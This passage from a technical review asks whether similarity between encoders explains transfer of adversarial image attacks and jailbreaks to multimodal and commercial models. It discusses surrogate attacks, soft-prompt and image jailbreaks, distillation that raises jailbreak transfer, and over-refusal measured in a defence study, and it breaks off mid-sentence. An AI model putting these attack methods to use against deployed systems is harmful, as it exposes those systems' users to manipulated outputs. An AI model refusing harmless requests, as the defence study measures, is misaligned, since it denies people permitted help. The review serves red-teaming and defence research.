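Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that if every coordinate has a variance of 1, the squares add up to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average. To get the score, we divide this by the corresponding sum for an encoder compared with itself. That sum is about $d + d^2/n$, where $d$ comes from the coordinates' own variances and the rest from accidental correlations within the encoder. The score for two unrelated encoders is therefore about

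$$\frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 images, widening both embeddings from 256 to 1,024 dimensions raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the encoders still share nothing. At 4,096 dimensions, the score reaches 0.8. These widths are realistic for that number of images, since the embeddings in the image-text comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined had between 0.19 and 8 times as many dimensions as there were images.

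This happens because the vectors for any two different images are almost at right angles in a very wide random embedding. The kernel, which is the table of inner products between images, then has large values on the diagonal, where each image is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else. Any two such kernels look alike, whatever the encoders have learned.

Real embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, so they behave like narrower ones, and the formula overstates the effect for them. But Gröger and colleagues still found the effect when they measured the chance level for pairs of real vision encoders on the same 1,024 images. The chance level rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88).

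The mutual nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids the problem, because its chance level depends on the numbers of neighbours and images but not on width. Huh and colleagues used this score to find that competent vision networks were more alike than weak ones, so width can't explain that result.

### Searching for the best layer

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the best of 2,304 tends to be higher than the best of 144.

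The inflation grows slowly with the number of layer pairs, $M$. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises that limit by about a quarter. But deeper networks are usually also wider, so the effects of depth and width add up in the comparisons meant to show convergence with scale.

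### Correcting scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure how high the score would be by chance and subtract that. They shuffle the images for one of the two networks, so that its embedding of a cat might be paired with the other network's embedding of a bridge, and compute the score again. Shuffling leaves each network's embeddings as they were, including their width and uneven variation, and destroys only the correspondence between the networks. After at least 200 shuffles, they take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the chance scores exceed. The corrected score is

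$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the chance threshold scores 0.

If the original score is the best match over many layer pairs, the correction has to repeat the search for the best match. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, search all the pairs again and record the highest score. In their simulations, correcting each pair separately and then picking the highest score still favoured deep networks.

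To see what the correction does when two encoders really are somewhat alike, suppose their CKA would be 0.3 with unlimited images and their embeddings vary equally in all directions. On $n$ images, the measured score is then about $(0.3n + d)/(n + d)$. The table shows the results for 1,024 images, using the average chance score as $\tau$.

| Width $d$ | Chance score | Measured score | Corrected score |
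|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

Someone who plotted the measured scores against width would see steady convergence, but the true similarity is the same in every row.

### What remains of the image-text trend

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. They gave the vision model 1,024 images and the language model the matching captions, then measured how closely the similarity between the two models tracked the language model's capability. The table gives the correlation before and after the correction.

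| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA already removes most of the chance agreement for a single pair of layers. It still showed a clear trend before the correction, perhaps because of the search over layers. After the correction it showed no trend. The 0.45 for linear CKA is well above zero, so that row alone doesn't rule out some convergence in the overall layout.

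These correlations with capability don't measure how similar the models are. All 204 pairs remained more alike than expected by chance on both kinds of score, but for CKA, the evidence that better models are more alike mostly disappeared.

The neighbour score kept its trend, so Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other as they improve. They found no such agreement on exactly how close those things are. A version of CKA restricted to very short distances was no higher than chance for most pairs.

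If this also held for pairs of vision encoders, it would not be enough for the simplest version of the convergence explanation of transfer, which requires one encoder's space to be a rotation of the other's, with all distances matching.

### Neighbours at a finer scale

Koepke and colleagues argue that even the remaining agreement between neighbours is coarse. Two models can pick the same neighbours for an image from 1,024 pictures simply because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, they might pick different images, both sensible matches. For example, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

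To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries and added more candidates, up to 15 million. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLlama, an open language model. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per image to about one for every twelve images. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Replacing the captions for a million images with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised agreement, but it still fell as the collection grew, so poor captions weren't the main cause.

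Agreement didn't fall as the collection grew, as long as the neighbourhood always contained the nearest 1% of images. In a collection of a million, that means 10,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood.

This is why they object to Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived the correction may be the same broad agreement about categories. The trend with capability also depended on the number of neighbours. Among a million images, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about the ten nearest neighbours, but they did agree more about the nearest 10,000.

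The objection is persuasive, at least for images and text. Gröger and colleagues tried other neighbourhood sizes, but these ranged from 10 to 100 among about 1,000 images, so all were at least as coarse.

The image-text trend may also have stalled. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including 36 newer than those in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the trend. Extrapolating from the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing the average did. But they used only DINOv2 encoders for vision, so we can't tell from this whether better vision encoders are becoming more like each other.

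### Images against images

Both critiques are mainly about comparisons between image and text representations. A transfer attack on a vision encoder depends on how two networks represent the same image, where agreement is much higher.

Koepke and colleagues compared models within one modality to check that the neighbour score doesn't collapse for every pair of models when the collection is large. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 35% to 45% of images, at every collection size up to a million. Two sizes of OpenLlama, compared on text, agreed for 59% to 62%. DINOv2 and a CLIP encoder, which are trained differently, agreed less often than the two DINOv2 models. As the collection grew, agreement within one modality fell by at most half, while agreement between images and text on the nearest neighbour fell by a factor of about 50.

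The two encoders pick the same image out of a million for more than a third of queries, which is strong evidence that their representations share detail. But both belong to one family, and a commercial encoder may resemble a public one less.

A second test, on ImageNet photographs, compared how models rank the distances between all pairs of images. The rank correlation was about 0.95 between vision models from the same family, and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The correlation between a vision model and a text model was only 51% to 58% of that between two vision models.

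Koepke and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the directions along which the embeddings vary most. For DINOv2 and OpenLlama, agreement peaked at 0.75 with three directions and dropped to 0.55 when they included the rest. For two vision models, including the rest lowered agreement by only 0.02. So a vision model and a language model share a coarse structure, while two vision models also agree on much of the finer structure.

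Neither critique therefore gives much reason to doubt that vision encoders are alike. But the convergence hypothesis requires them to grow more alike as they get larger, which a high level of agreement alone doesn't show.

### Vision encoders of different sizes

The most direct evidence on size comes from Koepke and colleagues, who compared six pairs of vision models using neighbour scores corrected by shuffling. On a collection of one image per ImageNet class, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. Pairs from the same family scored highest, and pairs that included small models or crossed families scored lowest.

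Convergence predicts this, but six pairs are very few, and they mix the effects of size and family. If a small model is also from a different family, we can't tell whether its size or its family lowered its score.

The differences also shrank when the collection contained twenty images from each class, and all the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Every model could then fill its list of neighbours with other images of the same class. So the smaller models seem to group images by class much as the larger ones do, and to differ more in which classes they place close together. If perturbed images behave the same way, a small surrogate could be good enough for an attack that only has to convey the general theme.

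Gröger and colleagues also compared vision encoders of different widths within the same family, but they did so to show that the chance level of similarity rises with width. They didn't report whether the corrected similarity also rises.

Older studies avoid the problem of mixed families by training the same network several times from different random starting weights. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that such networks become more similar as they get wider, as theories of extremely wide networks predict. This supports the idea that chance affects training less in larger networks. But networks with the same data, design and objective could become more alike without becoming more similar to networks trained in other ways. Results based on CKA would also need correcting for width, unless the researchers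 used far more images than dimensions.

A cleaner test would train encoders of several sizes with two different recipes, keep the training data fixed across sizes, and compare the recipes at each size. It would also choose the layer in advance, use many more images than dimensions, and correct the similarity scores against a shuffled baseline. If agreement between the recipes rose with size, that would be good evidence for convergence. If agreement rose only among encoders trained with the same recipe, larger encoders would be learning that recipe's solution more reliably.

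### What else makes encoders alike

Training objective seems to affect how similar vision encoders are more than size does. Ciernik and colleagues used CKA to measure the similarity of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The models fell into three groups: those that learned from labels, those that learned from images alone, and image-text models such as CLIP. Image-text models were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data. On a map that placed similar models close together, the models clustered by objective, with no obvious clustering by size or architecture.

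Embedding width probably doesn't explain these results. Ciernik and colleagues show that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA on ImageNet. With that many images, random embeddings of width 1,024 score only about 0.09. The amount of training data is a more serious problem. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, so their similarity could come partly from the scale or content of the data.

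The study mainly tested whether similarity measured on one dataset carries over to another, and found that it does only partly. If two models are more alike than another two on one dataset, this usually holds on a second dataset too, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. The correlation was most reliable among models that learned from images alone. Training objective affected the consistency of similarities across datasets more than model size did, although similarities were somewhat more consistent between models of similar size than between models of different sizes.

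Ciernik and colleagues also found that many pairs of models had high accuracy on ImageNet but low similarity. They found no such pairs on datasets that cover a single kind of thing, such as flowers. They suggest that models can classify varied photographs using different clues, such as the background, but have fewer options when telling similar flowers apart. This explanation resembles Huh and colleagues' argument that harder tasks allow fewer solutions, but the findings mean that the evidence for convergence depends on which images researchers use.

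The similarity among image-text models favours shared training as the explanation for why attacks transfer. An attacker who uses CLIP against another image-text encoder is working within the most uniform group in the study. The similarity between those two encoders needn't mean that all good vision models are converging.

Training data also seems to play a part. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) regressed the similarity of 435 pairs of representations on properties of the models, including size, depth, width, amount of training data and year of release. They used both the lower and the higher value of each property in a pair. Similarity was higher when both models had seen a lot of images or text, and when both were fairly recent.

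This suggests that the less well-trained model limits the agreement. But recent models tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a regression can't fully separate these effects. The 435 pairs also include text models, and only 66 compare two image representations.

Bangachev and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every input has a few attributes out of a long list, such as "red" or "has wheels". An encoder assigns a direction to each attribute, and an input's embedding is a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes, plus noise. The inner product of two embeddings then has three parts:

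$$\langle f(x_1), f(x_2)\rangle = \text{shared attributes} + \text{interference} + \text{noise}$$

The interference arises because the directions aren't exactly at right angles, so "red" overlaps slightly with "has wheels". An input's attributes are the same for every encoder, but the interference and noise differ between encoders. More training data reduces the noise, which makes encoders more alike.

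The model also provides a different explanation for why wider encoders look more similar, in which some of the extra similarity is genuine. With more dimensions, an encoder's attribute directions can be closer to right angles, which reduces the interference. Bangachev and colleagues found that this happens in real models, and argue that comparisons with random numbers may be misleading because real embeddings are highly structured.

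The two accounts are compatible. Gröger and colleagues use random numbers to explain the inflation, but their correction shuffles real embeddings, which preserves the embeddings' structure. Shuffling the images would remove a genuine gain from width, so the gain would show up as a score above the chance level. In the image-text comparisons, little of the trend in CKA remained after the correction, which suggests that any such gain there is small.

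In a separate test on text models, Bangachev and colleagues found that models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected from sampling noise. They add that models should hardly agree at all on inputs far from their training data. Adversarial images are very unusual inputs, so if the noise account is right, extra data could make encoders more alike on photographs while leaving them just as different on adversarial images.

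### A shared low-dimensional core

In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) claims that vision encoders share a small set of directions. Of the 14 encoders in the study, 12 learned to distinguish images, for example by their labels, and 2 learned to fill in hidden patches.

To find the common directions, Radwan passes the same images through several encoders, puts their features on a common scale, and joins each image's features into one vector. Principal component analysis then finds the 16 directions along which these joint vectors vary most. Because the analysis covers all the encoders at once, a pattern that appears in several of them is more likely to be among the 16.

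Radwan repeated this with five encoders on natural photographs, medical scans, satellite images and microscope images, and compared the resulting sets of directions. The median similarity between the sets for two kinds of image was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Directions computed from raw pixels scored 0.26, and random sets of 16 directions scored 0.19. With four more kinds of image, including sketches and pictures of galaxies, the median was 0.60.

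The 0.68 shows that one group of encoders has similar main directions on different kinds of image. This suggests that the core is a stable property of the group, but an attacker can't use the figure to judge how well any one encoder matches another.

The size of the core is also uncertain. Radwan estimates that it has only about 3.5 effective dimensions, yet the similarity between kinds of image kept rising, from 0.55 with 4 directions to 0.79 with 64. Radwan attributes the increase to noise around a small core, but it could also mean that the encoders share much more than the core. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree well beyond the top few directions, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

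Radwan also compared the encoders with each other, correcting for chance. The score was 7.4 times as high for the twelve encoders as for the two trained to fill in hidden patches, so the shared core depends on the type of training and isn't common to all capable vision models.

The other result comes from following a ResNet-50 through 50 passes over its training data. Its similarity to the core levelled off at 0.58 by the fifth pass, when its accuracy was only 46%. Its accuracy then rose to 76%, but it got no closer to the core. This experiment followed one network through training rather than comparing networks of different sizes, but it shows that a vision model can become much more accurate without becoming more like the others.

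## Does similarity between two encoders predict transfer between them?

If attacks transfer because encoders have similar embedding geometries, they should transfer best between the most similar encoders. The fragile-features explanation predicts a looser connection, because two encoders can embed ordinary photographs similarly and still rely on different faint patterns. One way to compare the explanations is to measure the similarity between encoders in many pairs and test whether it predicts how well attacks transfer between them.

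### Similarity and transfer among image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether similarity predicts transfer in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, using 20 convolutional image classifiers, from the small AlexNet to a large RegNet. They measured the similarity of every pair with CKA, ran 14 attacks on each network, and tested the resulting images on the other 19.

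For each surrogate network, Klause and Bunzel correlated its CKA similarity to the targets with the attack's success rate on them. The CKA scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. No attack showed a consistent correlation across surrogates. There were hints of a correlation for AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. The AlexNet result probably means little, since success rates on its targets differed by only about 7 percentage points.

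They then trained a decision tree, which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. The inputs were the similarity score for a pair of networks and the number of layers in each. The table shows the percentage of predicted success rates that were within one percentage point of the real ones.

| Attacks | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 96 | 74 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91 | 71 |
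| All attacks whose success varied little | 35 | 33 |
| White-box | 3 | 4 |
| All | 8 | 4 |

(Carlini and Wagner's attacks search for the smallest change that misleads a network.)

The figures above 90% probably aren't strong evidence that similarity predicts transfer. The success rates of those attacks had a standard deviation of only 3 points, so there was little variation to predict. The tree could also have predicted that variation without using similarity, because success depended mostly on the target and hardly at all on the surrogate, and the number of layers nearly identifies the target. SqueezeNet, for example, was most similar to MNASNet, yet the success rate for that pair was among the lowest. Klause and Bunzel didn't train a tree without the similarity scores, so we can't tell what the scores contributed. On white-box attacks, where success varied more, the tree did worse than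 always guessing the average.

The success rates reverse the usual pattern in two ways, which the paper doesn't explain. Most of the attacks succeeded on 92% to 94% of images when transferred, compared with an average of 87% on the networks they were computed on. One common attack also transferred better in its targeted version (75%) than in its untargeted one (46%). The networks may have misclassified many of these images for reasons unrelated to shared weaknesses.

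Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a large distortion can confuse networks that have nothing in common, so they prefer small budgets. They also count only images that every network gets right before the attack. The best of seven untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 transferred to three other classifiers 72% of the time on average with a budget of 16, and 14% of the time with a budget of 4.

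Even with perfect measurements, Klause and Bunzel could easily have missed a strong relationship, because similarity varied so little. Suppose the success rate rose linearly from 0% to 100% as CKA rose from 0 to 1. A standard deviation of 0.05 in CKA would then produce a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points in success. The success rates for the untargeted attack just mentioned had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the correlation would be about 5/19, or 0.26. With 19 targets per surrogate, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be distinguishable from chance.

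They also tried a score that compares only layers at similar depths, which widened the range to between 0.40 and 0.75, but the results were no better. So CKA doesn't seem to be a useful guide to transfer among ordinary classifiers, but the study provides little evidence about pairs of encoders that are much more alike than these.

Cox and Bunzel (2025) nonetheless treat the method as established in a related paper, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They propose that companies estimate their exposure by attacking their model from surrogates with both high and low CKA. They suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, taken from the earlier range, and report no new experiments. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average, so only about four of the 190 pairs of classifiers would be expected to fall beyond each one. Testing with varied surrogates is sensible,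 but there is little evidence for choosing them by CKA.

### Networks that share every attack

It isn't obvious in theory that similar geometry should be necessary for transfer. Gupta and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. (This is the Gupta who works on jailbreaks, not the one who fitted rotations between encoders.)

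The first network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and combines them using weights $w$ to give the output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second network's internal numbers are $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and its weights are $Q^\top w$. Its output is

$$(Q^\top w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The matrices cancel for every input, including a perturbed one. Any attack on the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks.

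Suppose an attacker could add a vector $\delta$ directly to both networks' internal numbers. This would change the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The two changes are equal for every $\delta$ only if the networks' internal coordinates line up along $w$, meaning that $Q^\top w = w$.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, they almost never do. The most effective $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$, and the share of its effect that carries over is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so this cosine is close to zero. Ignoring its sign, its average size is about

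$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 1{,}024$, that is $\sqrt{2/3217}$, or about 0.025. The second network's output typically changes by about 2.5% as much as the first's, and half the time in the wrong direction. Quadrupling $H$ halves the typical effect. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect as falling exponentially with $H$, but only their bound on the chance of a large effect falls that fast. At $H = 1{,}024$, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

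An attacker who sends a picture to a commercial model can change only the input, so the first half of the result is the more relevant one here. It implies that attacks can transfer perfectly between networks with quite different geometries. For example, take embeddings that vary equally along 100 directions, and let the second network stretch one of those directions tenfold. CKA between the two networks falls from 1 to

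$$\frac{100 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 99}} \approx 0.20$$

The second network's weights undo the stretching, so it still gives the same answer as the first to every image and has the same weaknesses. Attacks can therefore transfer perfectly between networks with a low CKA. They can also fail to transfer at all when CKA on ordinary photographs is perfect, as with target $h$ in the earlier armchair example. So similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, though it could still be a useful predictor in practice.

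### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal values

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction between the two kinds of attack on three kinds of model. For image classifiers, they trained ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. They looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the ones they were computed on, or slightly worse. Perturbations added to an internal layer worked much less well on new networks, though those added to the first layer occasionally transferred. Computing the perturbation on more networks, up to seven, made no clear difference.

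For language models, Gupta and colleagues attacked the internal values with *soft prompts*. A soft prompt is a list of vectors, here 80, that goes into the model alongside the vectors for the user's words but doesn't correspond to any words itself. They optimised soft prompts to make a model answer harmful requests, then inserted them into other models of the same width. Across eight models from several developers, the soft prompts almost never transferred, whereas earlier work had found that jailbreaks written in ordinary text characters do transfer.

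Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model further on three datasets, saving 13 versions in all. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were computed on. When two versions processed the same text, the average cosine similarity between their internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for unrelated models.

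CKA distinguished the two groups less well. It was above 0.99 for related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated ones. This makes sense for soft prompts, because CKA ignores rotation, while an attack on internal values works only if the coordinates themselves match. The scores are also unreliable, because Gupta and colleagues computed them from only 100 inputs. With so few inputs, even random vectors as wide as these models' (2,048 to 5,120 numbers) would score at least 0.95.

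The third test used 16 multimodal models. Text jailbreaks computed on two models at a time sometimes worked on every harmful request given to another model, and sometimes on none. They tended to transfer better to models built on the same language model. The type of vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because these tests used no images.

### Why image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer

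Text jailbreaks transferred between these models, but in Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier study, image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models of the same family. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects the language model inside a multimodal model more like a perturbation of its activations than like ordinary input. An image jailbreak would then fail to transfer for the same reason a soft prompt does.

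The analogy is useful, but the theorem doesn't prove it. An image is an input to the whole multimodal model, so if two models computed the same function, an image jailbreak would transfer between them perfectly. If the jailbreak fails to transfer, the models respond differently to that image. We still need to explain where the difference arises.

Gupta and colleagues' evidence points to the projector. They compared how different multimodal models represented the same 100 photographs. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language model, the representations were again very similar among models that shared a language model.

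They also tried optimising the vectors that come out of the projector instead of the pixels. These jailbreaks did transfer when inserted at the same point in other models. So the language models could respond similarly to the same vectors, but the earlier parts of each model turned the same picture into different vectors. The language models tested were presumably close relatives, since soft prompts rarely transferred between unrelated models.

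This may explain why the jailbreaks failed while attacks like M-Attack-V2 succeed. The explanation that follows is an inference from Gupta and colleagues' results, because they did not test attacks that match one image's embedding to another's.

An embedding-matching attack perturbs a picture of an armchair so that the surrogate's encoder places it near pictures of sports cars. For the attack to transfer, the target's encoder only has to do the same, because the target's developers have already trained its projector to convert features from that region into vectors that its language model interprets as a sports car. The surrogate can therefore have a completely different projector, or none.

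A jailbreak image can be optimised to use any features that pass through one projector and make one language model comply, whether or not the image resembles any particular content. Training another multimodal model does not push its projector to convert those features into something with the same effect. For the jailbreak to transfer, the encoders, projectors and language models would all have to respond alike to a very unusual input.

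This account fits two of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. Sharing a vision encoder didn't make jailbreaks transfer between models, and training the projector on a different schedule was enough to prevent transfer even when the models started from the same components.

But the projector can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues note that image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between some models that process images and text together from the start, without a separate encoder and projector of this kind. They also list other ways the failed jailbreaks differ from image attacks that have transferred. Some successful attacks change the visible meaning of the picture, some aim for generally toxic answers, and some seek one answer about one image. The failed jailbreaks had to make a model obey many different harmful requests, which may be harder to transfer. Gupta and colleagues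 say it is unclear which difference matters most.

Researchers could settle much of this by keeping the surrogates, targets and perturbation budget fixed and changing only the objective, from "describe a sports car" to "comply with any request". If only attacks with the first objective transferred, the objective would be the cause. They could also test a jailbreak for a single request to measure how much of the difficulty comes from having to cover many requests.

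### Raising and lowering similarity in language models

Similarity and transfer may be correlated because something else, such as shared training data, causes both. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models while controlling how many training examples they shared. More overlap made the models more similar. So did giving them more similar tasks, even when the training images stayed the same and only the labels changed, for instance from shapes to combinations of shape, digit and colour. Two models with overlapping data and tasks could also learn the same fragile patterns, and attacks would then transfer between them even if their similarity was not the cause.

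Experiments that change the similarity of two models are therefore more informative, and the main ones are on language models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) first looked for a correlation between similarity and transfer. They applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 text jailbreaks on 20 open models from three families. They measured similarity by how much two models agreed on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts.

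The study measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another. The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models. For dissimilar pairs, it was sometimes poor and sometimes just as good. High similarity therefore seemed sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

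Angell and colleagues then raised the similarity by *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the imitating model's safety training, they added its own refusals of harmful requests. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests.

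In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Angell and colleagues divide the number of neighbours the two models share by the number that either model picks, so this is equivalent to a rise from about 0.44 to 0.59 on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. New jailbreaks computed on the distilled models also transferred better than those computed on the originals.

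This is fairly good evidence that making a surrogate imitate its target improves transfer, even when the imitation covers only harmless material. It is weaker evidence that similar representations are the cause, because distillation also makes the models' outputs more alike, and because gains in transfer didn't closely follow gains in similarity during training. A selection effect is also possible, since the main measure counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the distilled model. If distillation made that model harder to jailbreak, the remaining jailbreaks might have been the ones that work on most models.

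Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tried the opposite intervention as a defence. They trained a language model to lower the CKA between its representations of harmful prompts and those of another, fixed model. Other parts of the training pushed it towards refusing harmful requests and kept its behaviour on harmless ones close to normal. For Mistral, an open model, the success rate of jailbreaks transferred from other models fell from 36% to about 1%.

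But training without the CKA part also stopped the transferred jailbreaks. The table shows three versions of the defended Mistral model. The last row is the increase, in percentage points, in how often each version refused harmless requests that sound risky.

| | Chosen setting | No CKA part | Strong CKA part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA with the fixed model on harmful prompts | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
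| Success of transferred jailbreaks | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Increase in unnecessary refusals | 4 | 32 | 49 |

Without the CKA part, the two models were about twice as similar as in the chosen setting, yet no transferred jailbreak worked. The CKA part seems mainly to have helped the model avoid refusing too much. Attacks made directly on the defended model also became less effective in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. Similarity to another model shouldn't matter for those attacks, so the defence probably made the models harder to jailbreak in general. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared geometry, which Wertheizer and colleagues conclude governs transfer.

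Among models from the same family, similarity measured by CKA and jailbreak transfer had a rank correlation of 0.91. Among models from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to share fewer jailbreaks. Three other similarity scores also correlated positively with transfer within families and negatively across them. Similar geometry alone would not explain this reversal. A better explanation is that models from one family share training data and methods that make them both similar and vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

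It is uncertain how far these jailbreak results carry over to images, because a text jailbreak exploits how a language model decides whether to comply, while M-Attack-V2 exploits how an encoder recognises things. But the distillation experiment would be straightforward to repeat with open vision encoders. Researchers could train a surrogate to reproduce a target encoder's embeddings of ordinary photographs, then check whether targeted attacks transfer better. If the two encoders became more similar on ordinary photographs but transfer didn't improve, this would be strong evidence against the simple convergence explanation.

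### Which kind of similarity matters

Similarity on ordinary images may be the wrong thing to measure. Wang and colleagues instead compare how sensitive two models are to changes in each part of an image. For each pixel value, they record +1 if raising it would increase the model's error, −1 if it would reduce the error, and 0 if it would make almost no difference. The cosine between the two models' lists measures how closely their sensitivities agree. This is a simplified version of the cosine between gradients, which earlier work had already linked to transfer.

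Standard classifiers and vision encoders produced noisy sensitivity maps that agreed little with each other. Adversarially trained ones were most sensitive in the parts of the image that show the object, and their maps were more alike, even across architectures. Transfer followed a similar pattern when Wang and colleagues changed the vision encoder in the multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 and kept the projector and language model fixed. Attacks transferred weakly from standard CLIP to adversarially trained encoders, and better among the adversarially trained ones.

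This is a clean test of the encoders because nothing else in the model varies. But adversarially trained encoders resist all attacks, so poor transfer from CLIP partly reflects the target's robustness. For classifiers, we can use Wang and colleagues' results to correct for this. With a budget of 4, a simple untargeted attack on one adversarially trained classifier worked on another for about 2% to 10% of images, averaged over surrogates. A direct attack on the same targets worked for only 14% to 42%. Transferred attacks were therefore 12% to 23% as successful as direct ones.

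Sharing an architecture didn't help attacks transfer. The same attack succeeded 5.6% of the time from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a standard one, and 0.4% of the time in the other direction. The more robust network was the better surrogate, as Springer and colleagues had also found.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* reports that encoders also differ in which regions of an image are important to them, and that these regions differ from those LLaVA relies on when it writes its answer. Both mismatches could weaken transfer, because a perturbation might change the patches that matter most to the surrogate and leave intact those that the target uses. Neither CKA nor the nearest-neighbour score would reveal this, since both compare embeddings of whole images and don't measure which regions the information came from.

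It may also matter which directions of the embedding space two encoders share. Take the ten directions along which each encoder's embeddings of 1,000 images vary most, and record how the images are spread along them. If the columns of $U_m$ and $U_n$ hold these patterns for encoders $m$ and $n$, scaled to length 1 and at right angles to each other, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{10}\,\|U_m^\top U_n\|_F^2$$

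The score is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space, and about 0.01 (10/1,000) for random patterns across 1,000 images. Among eight large public encoders trained on images and text, the average score is 0.60 for the ten directions along which embeddings vary most and 0.12 for the ten along which they vary least. These encoders therefore have much more in common in the directions of greatest variation, but even the directions of least variation overlap more than they would by chance.

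However, one encoder's ten leading patterns account for only about 17% of the variation in another's embeddings. A perturbation optimised on a single surrogate can therefore exploit many directions specific to that model, as AttackVLM's may.

An attack can try to avoid the problem by matching images only along the leading directions. One such attack, with the same eight encoders as surrogates, succeeded on 94% of images on average across seven open multimodal models. M-Attack succeeded on 72%, but it used fewer surrogates and far fewer reference pictures, so the choice of directions may not explain the gain. Replacing the leading directions with a learned nonlinear compression of the embeddings lowered the rate only to 91%. A sharper test would run the attack twice with the same surrogates and pictures, once along the leading directions and once along the rest.

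## Will attacks from small encoders get easier or harder as targets grow?

Attack success rates on commercial models show no common trend across generations. M-Attack worked on 95% of images with GPT-4o and 98% with GPT-5, but only 40% with GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate on Anthropic's Claude models rose from 29% to 85% over roughly the same period. Outsiders don't know whether the encoders in these models grew, so open encoders of known size are a better guide to the effect of size, though results on them are mixed.

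### What each explanation predicts

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's similarity to the intended content rises by about

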